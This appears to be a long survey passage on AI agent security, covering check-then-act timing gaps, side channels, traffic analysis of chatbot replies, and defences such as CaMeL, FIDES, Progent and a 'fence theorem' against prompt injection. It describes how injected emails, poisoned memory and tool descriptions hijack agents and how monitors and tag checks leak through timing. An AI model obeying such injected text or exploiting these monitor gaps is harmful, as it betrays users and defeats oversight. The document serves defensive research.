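The problem is older than agents. A Unix program might check a file by name and then open it by name, but by then the name could refer to another file. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two standard remedies. The program can keep hold of the file itself instead of its name, or combine the check and the use in one atomic operation, which nothing else can interrupt.

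### Why agents leave a longer gap

An ordinary program can act almost immediately after a check, but an agent has to send the result to a model and wait for its decision. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) measured an average of 1.77 seconds between one tool call and another that depended on it. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured an average of 6.51 seconds between looking and acting for an agent that operates a desktop computer through screenshots. Something the assistant read in its second step may also still guide its tenth. Human approval can add hours if the clerk approves in the afternoon what the assistant proposed in the morning.

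For accidental changes, the risk depends on the length of the gap. If changes occur at random at an average rate $\lambda$, the chance that at least one falls within a gap of length $\Delta$ is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda\Delta}$$

If a price changes once an hour on average, the probability that it changes between the check and the action is about 0.28% for a gap of ten seconds and 0.003% for a tenth of a second. An attacker who controls the price doesn't have to rely on chance, because they can choose when to change it.

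Agents often can't check a condition and act on it in a single atomic operation. A web page keeps running its own scripts while the model generates its next action, and Jiang and colleagues point out that browsers give an outside program no standard way to freeze the page or to combine a check and a click into one step.

Rashidi finds the same pattern elsewhere in agent security, such as when a runtime approves a tool once and then trusts it indefinitely. A patched flaw in Claude Code had a similar cause. Older versions could run an untrusted project's code before the user had said whether to trust it. Even so, only two of the 39 papers in Rashidi's survey, *Mind the Gap* and the browser study by Jiang and colleagues, are mainly about TOCTOU.

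### How often agents act on old information

Lilienthal and Hong started with the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo and removed those unsuited to studying TOCTOU, such as tasks with only one tool call. Of the 66 that remained, they judged by hand that 56 had a potential flaw, because one call read something and a later call assumed it hadn't changed. These are opportunities for something to go wrong, not observed failures. They then tried three mitigations:

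- **Prompt rewriting.** A model rewrites the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. The number of plans with the flaw fell from 55 to 53.
- **State monitoring.** A model lists pairs of tools that could form a risky sequence, and the runtime stops the agent before it completes one. This detected 25% of the flaws in the benchmark's own tool sequences and 14% in the sequences the agent planned.
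- **Tool fusing.** The runtime combines a risky pair into one tool, so the model doesn't deliberate in between. On tasks in the messaging program Slack, the gap fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three in place, the share of executed trajectories with the flaw fell from 12% to 8%, and the average gap fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. In a set of 66 tasks, the number of flawed trajectories fell from about eight to about five, which could easily be chance. The paper also doesn't explain why so few executed trajectories had the flaw when 55 of the 66 plans did.

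The shorter gap is more convincing, but fusing the two calls works only if ordinary code can make the decision that comes between them. Code can compare a premium with $600, but if the assistant has to read a letter of complaint before deciding on a refund, the model has to run between the calls, which takes time.

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents that use web browsers, on nine constructed pages and five real websites. In five of these 14 cases the page layout changed, in seven a value such as a price changed, and in two a time limit expired. Seven agents failed every case. The other three passed the five layout cases, because they select a button by its identity rather than its position on the screen, but failed the other nine.

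The constructed pages changed on a schedule designed to catch agents while they were thinking. The results therefore show that agents act on old information when a page changes, but not how often pages change in normal use. Some of the failures are also minor. In one case, an agent fails if it reports a share price that has since moved, which could also happen to a person reading out a live price.

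The mitigation records changes to the page while the model is processing and cancels the action if there were any. It was tested on one agent, which had failed all 14 cases without it and failed none with it, in ten runs per case. Each step took less than 0.05 seconds longer. Adding a warning about page changes to the agent's instructions, without the mitigation, made no measurable difference. A gap of about 0.13 seconds remained between the final check and the action. In two stress tests of 1,000 trials each, changes aimed at that gap succeeded twice in one test and three times in the other.

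The agent failed none of the cases, so it never acted on an outdated page, but it may not have finished its tasks, because the mitigation stops the agent and alerts the user. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a harmless change, such as a new advertisement, can also trigger the mitigation. They measured the delay but not how often the mitigation would interrupt ordinary work, so the result has the same weakness as a recall reported without a false-positive rate.

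### Checking at the moment of the write

The insurer has better options inside its own database, because databases do offer atomic operations. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared several checks on PostgreSQL, a widely used database. They scripted 16 types of operation, such as restarting a job or revoking someone's access, and forced changes into the gap before the write. Some changes made the operation unsafe and others were irrelevant to it.

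| Check before the write | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that blocked the write |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | Not reported |
| A separate check, then the write | 45.5% | Not reported |
| Block if anything has changed | 0% | 100% |
| Block if this record has changed since the runtime read it | 0% | 80% |
| Test the required conditions as part of the write | 0% | 0% |

The separate check was no better than having no check, because the change always came after it. The 45.5% depends on the mix of changes in the test, so it isn't an estimate of how often this would happen to a real business.

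For the insurer, the last row would be a command to renew the policy only if the premium is at most $600, with the database testing the premium as it writes the renewal. A new phone number on Ana's record wouldn't block the renewal, but a new premium of $700 would. But the database can test only the conditions that someone has written down. When Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that their conditions didn't cover, all five got through.

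The check on whether a record has changed compares version numbers, which increase with every edit, so it also needs a reliable source for those numbers. When the database used the version number that the model had written in its proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, mostly because some small models often wrote the wrong number. No decisions led to unsafe writes when the database used the runtime's own record of the version.

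### Changes that snapshots miss

Some checkers compare a snapshot from before the agent's work with one from after it. Suppose a colleague mistypes Ben's bank account number at 10:00, the agent pays a claim to that account at 10:01, and the colleague corrects the number at 10:02. Snapshots of Ben's record at 9:55 and 10:05 are identical, so comparing them doesn't reveal that the money went to the wrong account. Taking snapshots more often would make such a miss less likely but wouldn't rule it out.

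A log of every write would show both edits. Zheng and colleagues' test database kept one automatically, and they used it to judge what had happened. A version number would also help, because the correction would increase it again rather than restore its old value.

A snapshot can also miss a change that is still present if it doesn't capture the part that changed. Xu tested a defence that compares screenshots and lists of open windows just before the agent acts. It caught all 180 attacks that used pop-up notifications or other windows, but almost none of those that altered a web page without visible sign.

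### What a permitted reply can reveal

A runtime can also leak information when every action and every message is allowed. Suppose Ana asks about Ben, and the assistant gives the same refusal whether or not he is a customer. If the refusal takes two seconds longer when there is a record to open, Ana can learn from the delay whether he is a customer. The delay is a side channel, and errors, refusals and the amount of network traffic can leak information in the same way.

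A detector that reads messages can't detect leaks through timing, because it gives the same text the same verdict however long the reply took. Its recall therefore doesn't measure protection against these leaks.

CaMeL, which tracks where each piece of data came from and checks tool calls against rules, has this problem too. Narisetty and colleagues quote its designers' conclusion that it "is vulnerable to side-channel attacks". The designers demonstrated two side channels in CaMeL, one through actions that depend indirectly on private data and one through errors, and discussed a timing channel, which their implementation mitigates.

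A security check can itself become a side channel. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, explain that whether a system blocks an action may depend on private data, so an observer who can see that something was blocked learns a little about the data. Most formal guarantees tolerate a leak of about one bit per run, but the leaks add up if someone can run the system repeatedly. If an observer can tell $m$ outcomes apart, $k$ runs reveal at most

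$$k \log_2 m$$

bits. With two outcomes and a limit of five attempts, that is five bits, enough to narrow 10,000 possible codes to about 313. Without a limit on attempts, there is no useful bound.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

Chatbots usually send their replies in small pieces as the model generates them. Encryption hides the words but not the size or timing of each piece, so an internet provider or the operator of a café's Wi-Fi can observe a pattern that depends on the text. *What was your prompt?*, a 2024 study by Weiss and colleagues, used the sizes to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026).

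In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft tested whether an observer of encrypted traffic could pick out conversations on one sensitive topic. They sent 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers on the resulting traffic. They scored each classifier by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 100% if it ranks every target conversation above the others. The best classifier scored above 98% for most models. Scores were lower for Google's Gemini models (82% to 84%) and Amazon's Nova models (71% to 78%).

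They also projected that, for 17 models, an observer could find at least 20% of the target conversations with 100% precision if only one conversation in about 10,000 were on the topic. They warn that this is an extrapolation, and the sample is too small to support it. Even if a classifier had raised no false alarms on the 11,716 unrelated questions, the Wilson upper limit on its false-positive rate would be 0.033%. At that rate, there would be about three false alarms for every 10,000 unrelated conversations, and precision could be as low as 6%. The study shows that the traffic reveals the topic, but not that mass surveillance would be this accurate.

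By November 2025, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had deployed fixes. Other providers declined to act or didn't reply. OpenAI and Microsoft add text of random length to each piece, which disguises its size. On a Microsoft-hosted model, the random text lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or think the fix probably removes the practical risk from current techniques, but they work for one of the companies that adopted it.

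*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) later extended this to groups of agents. Its attacks were 97.7% accurate at identifying which of ten models had produced the traffic, 76.7% accurate at identifying which of six kinds of request a user had made, and up to 90.7% accurate at identifying which of ten kinds of task a group of agents was doing. With all information about sizes removed, the attacks still identified the agents' task 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, so random padding alone would not hide what the agents were doing.

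These tests favoured the observer, who knew the list of possible answers and had example traffic for each. The researchers ran open models themselves. Accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when they tested the classifier on agents organised differently from those it was trained on. An observer of the insurer's traffic might learn that the assistant is handling a claim rather than a renewal, but nothing in these results suggests the observer could read Ben's account number.

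### What it costs to close a side channel

Tallam and Miller suggest hiding differences in timing by making sensitive operations take as long as the slowest one. If most of the assistant's lookups take two seconds and the slowest takes thirty, every lookup would take thirty. They also suggest handling errors and successes the same way, and limiting how often a program may repeat a step when the number of repetitions depends on private data. Such a limit could stop the assistant from finishing a long list.

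Stricter control of information can also make an agent less useful. In its designers' tests, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used almost three times as many tokens. Garby and colleagues found a larger drop on the banking tasks, where turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share it completed. Those checks govern where data may go, so this result doesn't show how much usefulness an agent would lose if only the side channels were closed.

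For encrypted traffic, a provider can send dummy messages, which McDonald and Bar Or found typically doubles or triples the traffic. It can also send several words at a time, which makes replies appear less smoothly. The insurer could have its assistant receive each reply in one piece, but the clerk would then wait longer for the first word. An observer could still see the total size, but it reveals less. In one of Pouryousef and colleagues' tests, an observer identified the kind of request 37% of the time from the total volume of a response alone, and 67% of the time when also using the size and timing of the pieces. Guessing would have been right 17% of the time.

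## Can a runtime offer a proof instead of a detection rate?

A runtime can offer a proof that untrusted text can't cause certain actions, whatever the text says, but not a proof that it will recognise every attack. If the insurance assistant can't send email after it has read Ana's message, Ana can't change that by rewording the message, and no detector has to spot the attack.

CaMeL, FIDES and Progent all work this way, and all three stopped nearly every attack in their designers' benchmark tests. Those results are still measurements on fixed attacks. The designers' proofs are narrower, and Progent's had almost no bearing on its benchmark result.

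### CaMeL: fix the plan before reading anything untrusted

CaMeL uses two language models. The privileged model sees the clerk's request but no untrusted content, and it writes the plan as a short program. If the clerk asks for a reply to Ana, the program might read her email, look up her record, have a reply drafted and send it to her. The quarantined model reads the email and drafts the reply, but it has no tools. An ordinary interpreter runs the program, so nothing in the email can add a step. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces this division to a pattern Willison proposed in 2023.

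The email can still influence the values that the steps use, so the interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it, and checks the tags against the tool's policy before every call. Suppose the clerk had asked for a comparison of Ana's policy with Ben's. A reply drafted from both records would carry the tags of both, and the tool's policy could bar the interpreter from sending it to Ana.

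Narisetty and colleagues report that no injections within CaMeL's threat model succeeded when its designers tested it on AgentDojo. Using CaMeL meant slightly fewer completed tasks and almost three times as many tokens (see the previous section). These are all benchmark results, and Dongol (2026) notes in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that CaMeL's designers argue for its security from its design but have not proved it.

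The argument is convincing for the order of the steps, because an email can't change a program that already exists, but it is weaker for what the steps produce. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that the quarantined model is still open to injection, so an attacker could hide sensitive data in a drafted reply or use the reply to pass further injections to the user's coworkers. The tags can stop the data from leaving only if someone has written the right policy for each tool. Tallam and Miller expect a large organisation with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent policies.

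### FIDES: label the data and check the labels

FIDES is a Microsoft design that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe. Every piece of data has two labels. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists the people who may read it. If the model writes something after reading two sources with permitted readers $R_1$ and $R_2$, the permitted readers of the new text are

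$$R_1 \cap R_2$$

and the new text is untrusted if either source was. The runtime then applies two rules. It takes a consequential action only if trusted data alone led to it, and it sends data only to people who may read it. The first rule can be more precise. For example, a policy might require trusted data for the decision to send an email and for the choice of recipient, but let the body draw on a web search.

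An ordinary agent under these rules would be stuck as soon as it read an email, because the email would make its whole context untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable. The main model receives only the variable's name, which it can pass to a tool or to a quarantined model.

Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, a property under which no secret flows directly into anything the attacker can observe. The attacker may still infer something about a secret from the agent's choice of actions or from timing. They considered a stronger property that covers inferences from the agent's choices, but it would essentially forbid the agent from taking any publicly visible action after reading a secret.

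The best-known FIDES result is not part of this proof. On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies switched on. Both counts follow a manual review, since AgentDojo's own scoring gave 160 and 3. Two choices made zero easier to reach:

- Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels were bound to be right for these attacks. The insurer would have to label its data without knowing where the next attack will appear.
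- The review discounted cases in which the policy allowed the attacker's action, such as some Slack messages without links. That is reasonable for testing whether FIDES enforces its policy, but it doesn't show that the policy prevents harm.

With no attack under way, FIDES completed an average of 50% of the tasks across the four applications, compared with 84% for the ordinary agent. Part of the gap arose because the model, GPT-4o, often confused the variables. With the stronger o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%. The gap would probably be smaller with current models, but even a better model can't complete tasks that the policy forbids.

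### Progent: rules for every tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a checker between the agent and its tools. The checker enforces a policy, which is a list of rules about tool names and arguments, such as "the assistant may send email only to Ana". It blocks any call that no rule allows, which is the opposite of Agentao's default.

A language model writes the first policy from the clerk's request, before the agent has read anything untrusted. It may propose changes as the agent learns more, and some of what the agent learns may come from an attacker. A solver therefore works out whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one did not. If it wouldn't, the change takes effect immediately. Otherwise someone has to approve it. If $A(P_i)$ is the set of calls that policy $P_i$ allows, then between approvals

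$$A(P_0) \supseteq A(P_1) \supseteq A(P_2) \supseteq \dots$$

Shi and colleagues prove this property, which they call monotonic confinement. An email can fool the model that writes the policy, but it can't give the agent new permissions unless someone agrees. The proof doesn't establish that the first policy was right. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes a similar point, calling hand-written policies error-prone.

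On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rates were 70.3% and 3.9%. In these tests, the system automatically approved every request for new permissions, to imitate a careless user. Monotonic confinement therefore restricted nothing, and the 1.0% mostly measures how well GPT-4o wrote policies. The first policy, without updates, brought the rate down to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every request for more permissions, no attack succeeded.

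There is also some evidence that Progent holds up against attackers who adapt. It did so in the small adaptive test by Narisetty and colleagues. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated attacker, which learned only whether its attempts had worked, against five defences that stopped nearly all fixed attacks on a GPT-4o-mini agent. The attacker did better than the fixed attacks against four of the five, but not against Progent. It didn't know which defence it faced, so the test doesn't cover an attacker who has read Progent's rules.

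Progent doesn't cover attacks that need only the permissions the task requires, which is why it barely helped against the refund attacks by Zhang, Bertran and colleagues.

### Why the classical standard of secrecy rejects useful agents

Dongol's November 2026 paper starts from what a proof about leaks should say. The classical answer is noninterference, which requires that nothing the attacker sees depends on the private data. Let $O(u, s)$ be what the attacker observes after writing the text $u$ when the private data are $s$. Noninterference requires

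$$O(u, s_1) = O(u, s_2) \quad \text{for all } u, s_1, s_2$$

Dongol gives the example of an assistant that answers emailed meeting requests with its user's availability. The reply depends on a private calendar, so noninterference rejects the assistant, even though it is doing its job. Noninterference would also reject the insurance assistant, because Ana's renewal date comes from a private record.

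The usual fix is a release policy, which lists everything the agent may disclose. Someone has to write one for each task, and it doesn't show how much an injection adds to what the agent discloses, which is what Dongol wants to know.

### Relative security: compare the agent with one that never obeys

Dongol compares the real agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is relatively secure if the reference agent already has every leak that it has. Slightly simplified, for any two possible values $s_1$ and $s_2$ of the private data,

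$$\exists u:\ O(u,s_1) \neq O(u,s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists u':\ O_{\text{ref}}(u',s_1) \neq O_{\text{ref}}(u',s_2)$$

The texts $u$ and $u'$ can differ. Suppose an email that isn't a meeting request contains the instruction "send your calendar", and the meeting assistant obeys. This doesn't violate relative security, because the sender could have learned the same thing by asking for a meeting. If the email also gets the assistant to send a password reset code, that violates relative security, because no email would make the reference agent reveal the code.

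The idea comes from research on processors, which save time by predicting what a program will do next and can leak secrets when a prediction is wrong. A processor is secure in this sense if running a program with prediction leaks no more than running it without.

In Dongol's framework, the attacker chooses which text the model treats as an instruction and when it obeys. The framework therefore gives no guarantee for a defence that relies on the model's cooperation. Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text and asks the model not to obey it, fails in the framework however the text is marked. No proof of this type can rely on spotlighting, although it may still be useful with a real model.

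Dongol points out a weakness in the definition. Suppose an assistant is meant to tell people only whether their guess at a four-digit code is correct, but an injection makes it reveal the code. The assistant still counts as relatively secure, because the attacker could have told any two codes apart by guessing one of them. In practice, the attacker gets in one message what might have taken thousands of guesses. Dongol also defines a stricter version, in which the choice of $u'$ may not depend on the private data, and this assistant does not satisfy it.

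Security also doesn't imply usefulness. A monitor that blocks every call is relatively secure, so the insurer would have to check separately that its assistant can finish its work.

### The fence theorem

A fence is a rule that takes tools away from the agent once it may have read untrusted content. Dongol's fence theorem states that an agent with a fence is relatively secure, whatever its plan, under these conditions:

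- When the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor revokes every tool that an injected instruction could call.
- The monitor never gives those tools back.
- Each injection causes a single tool call, not a whole program.
- The model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance. The injected call may contain private data, but when the model obeys may not depend on private data or on the monitor's answers.
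- The attacker sees the content and order of the agent's visible actions, but not when each step happens.
- The run ends. For runs that may continue forever, the theorem also requires that the model doesn't obey injections endlessly.

In the proof, the monitor silently denies every injected call, so the call changes nothing the attacker can see, and the reference agent can wait while this happens. The theorem also holds under the stricter definition that handles the guessing example. Dongol used Claude to help generate the proofs, and the proof checker Isabelle verified them, so the main concern is whether a real runtime meets the theorem's conditions, rather than errors in the logic.

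The fixed schedule may be the hardest condition to establish for a real model, because the model reads private data and the attacker's text together. The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who breaks the schedule while the monitor denies every injected call, though it isn't obvious how the attacker would benefit.

The position of the fence matters too. Suppose the clerk asks for a summary of Ana's latest email and a confidential fraud file, to appear only on the clerk's screen. The plan includes a "lock" step that revokes the email-sending tool. Dongol analyses three orders, which for this task would be:

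| Fence | Order of steps | What an injected instruction could send to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Late | Read the email, read the fraud file, lock | The fraud file |
| Middle | Read the email, lock, read the fraud file | Private data left in memory from earlier work |
| Early | Lock, read the email, read the fraud file | Nothing |

The late fence fails because the model can follow the instructions in the email after reading the file but before the lock. The middle fence closes that gap, but the assistant may still have Ben's bank details from its last task, and it can send them between reading the email and locking. Only the early fence leaves no such gap. In a processor, a fence can go just before the code that leaks. An injection brings its own leaking call, which the model may make at any point after reading it, so the fence has to go before the model reads the email.

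### An approval that leaks through timing

If the clerk had asked for a reply to Ana, the early fence would have blocked it. The clerk could instead approve the reply. But if the clerk approves only the use of the email tool, an injected call can use up the approval first and send private data. Approving the exact message, which Dongol calls Call Approval, is safer.

Suppose the clerk approves a reply to Ana that reads "1 March", her renewal date. Her email contains an instruction to send her Ben's renewal date, which is in the assistant's memory, and the model obeys just before the planned reply. There are two cases:

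- If Ben's policy renews on another day, the injected message differs from the approved one. The monitor denies it, and the planned reply goes out on the next step.
- If Ben's policy also renews on 1 March, the injected message matches the approved one, so the monitor lets it through. This uses up the approval, and the monitor denies the planned reply.

Ana receives one message saying "1 March" in both cases, so an attacker who sees only the messages learns nothing about Ben. Dongol proves this for any injected instruction to send a message, provided the model eventually stops obeying it. But if the dates match, the message goes out one step earlier. An attacker who also sees when each step happens learns whether Ben's policy renews on the same day as Ana's, which the reference agent would never reveal.

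An attacker might not notice a difference of one step over ordinary email, because delivery times vary, but would be more likely to notice it in a chat window. The same software is therefore secure or insecure depending on what the attacker can observe, so a vendor that advertises a proof also has to state what it assumes the attacker can observe.

Besides timing, an observer might use whether a message arrives. When Dongol's attacker sees only messages, the definition compares two runs only if the same number of messages reaches the attacker between one untrusted read and the next. Suppose an injection makes the agent request a permitted web page if a secret is 0 and a forbidden page otherwise. Someone watching for the permitted request could learn the secret, but the definition never compares the two runs. Dongol's analysis with step timing catches this leak.

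### What the proofs exclude

Dongol's framework covers only leaks, so it excludes injections that make an agent act without revealing anything. If Ana's email gets the assistant to cancel Ben's policy but Ana learns nothing new, the assistant can still count as relatively secure. The framework also excludes most side channels, systems with several agents, and tools whose replies depend on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs.

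The framework assumes the planner wrote a correct plan. If the planner misunderstands the clerk and includes a step that sends Ana the fraud file, the reference agent sends it too, so the run still satisfies relative security.

Dongol excludes poisoned tools in general but models one reported attack, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions. The modelled attack fails if the runtime treats the description as untrusted content and raises the fence when the agent reads it. This defence doesn't cover a tool that misbehaves when the agent calls it.

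The largest exclusion is agents that choose each step as they go. They have no plan that predates the untrusted content, so there is no reference agent to compare them with. The assistant in the first section works this way, so the insurer would have to rebuild it around fixed plans before the theorem applied.

| Design | Guarantee | Assumes | Excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Untrusted text can't add steps to the plan, and data passes a policy check before each tool call (argued from the design) | An honest user, a correct interpreter and correct policies | Misleading text, some side channels |
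| FIDES | Secrets don't flow directly to people who may not read them (proved as explicit secrecy) | An honest user, trustworthy tool descriptions, correct labels and policies | Leaks through the choice of actions, timing and other side channels |
| Progent | Permissions don't grow without approval (proved) | An honest user, a suitable first policy, careful approvals | Attacks within the permissions, misleading text |
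| Dongol's framework | With a fence, injections reveal nothing that the reference agent would not (proved and machine-checked) | A fixed plan, a monitor that checks every call and every untrusted read, and the theorem's other conditions | Harmful actions without a leak, most side channels, most poisoned tools, planner errors, agents that choose every step |

Everything in the table depends on the user being honest, and that assumption fails if the clerk pastes in an attacker's text. Other assumptions have failed in real products. For long conversations, Dongol lets the monitor give tools back at the start of a fresh session if the session clears everything the model retains from untrusted content. In SpAIware, an attack on ChatGPT reported in 2024, a malicious page got the assistant to store an instruction in its long-term memory. Later sessions loaded that memory, so each began with the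 attacker's text in the context. Dongol shows that the guarantee holds again if the runtime treats the memory as untrusted and applies the fence when loading it.

Tags can also miss a leak. Dongol models a plan that asks the quarantined model a question and sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. Both numbers are public, so they pass a CaMeL-style tag check, but an injection can make the choice between them reveal private notes. CaMeL has a strict mode intended to prevent this, but Dongol leaves that mode to future work.

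### Tasks that have to act on what a stranger wrote

These designs work best when the user's request determines every step, but many requests don't. If the clerk asks the assistant to check the inbox and book any meetings people have requested, the right actions depend on text from strangers.

FIDES has a partial solution. The quarantined model reads the emails and can answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether one of them requests a meeting. The main model sees this one-bit answer, which is too short to contain instructions. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and names into a variable, and the main model passes the variable to the calendar without reading it. An attacker can still cause a false booking, but not a bank transfer. Costa and colleagues did not include these restricted answers in their benchmark test, so their effect on the benchmark results is unmeasured.

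This approach works less well when the possible actions are hard to list in advance. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocked them, as it was designed to. Costa and colleagues classify 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks as dependent on data the agent reads along the way, compared with only 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks.

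Benchmarks with few tasks that require replanning understate how much usefulness an agent loses by following a fixed plan. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring the agent to revise its plan. That is far fewer than Costa and colleagues' classification implies, because a task can depend on data without needing a new plan. *AgentDyn*'s own 60 tasks all require replanning and include helpful third-party instructions, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first. On these tasks, CaMeL's usefulness dropped severely because it kept to its original plan. Progent lost usefulness because accurate rules are harder to write when the agent has more tools, and these tasks had about 33 tools on average, compared with 20 in AgentDojo.

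Attacks succeed most often on the tasks least suited to fixed plans. Ma and colleagues sorted requests by how much the user had specified, and found that attacks succeeded far more often when the user named no action and deferred to the content. They add that people usually leave details to the agent, since that is much of the reason to have one.

Progent and CaMeL can prompt the user for approval when a task needs more than the rules allow. Progent rarely does this, since only 6% of its policy updates in the AgentDojo tests needed approval, but those few requests are difficult to judge. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a to-do list in one email gives the agent a legitimate reason to request three new tools, an injection in another email leads it to request a fourth, and the user has to tell them apart. On ASB, most of Progent's failures involved malicious tools with names and descriptions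 so close to those of legitimate ones that Shi and colleagues doubt a person could identify them without knowing beforehand which to trust. The perfect score with human review on AgentDojo came from people reviewing policies for an experiment, who were probably more careful than a busy office worker would be.

The remaining option is to give up the capability. In one of Dongol's models, a CaMeL-style tag check is secure no matter how the quarantined model behaves, because the monitor blocks every reply computed from private notes, including the honest one. A vendor could truthfully call that assistant provably secure, but the insurer could not use it to answer Ana.

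Narisetty and colleagues found that Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task in their test, because a model has to write and update the policies. The extra computation may matter less as models become cheaper.

Some of the insurer's tasks need a check that none of these designs provides. Suppose an email from Ana's address asks the assistant to change the bank account for her claim payments. With FIDES, the clerk's instruction could authorise the change, and the account number could pass from the email to the database without the main model reading it. The email would not have hijacked the assistant, but if a thief had broken into Ana's mailbox, the account number would be the thief's. The insurer would need to phone Ana to find out.
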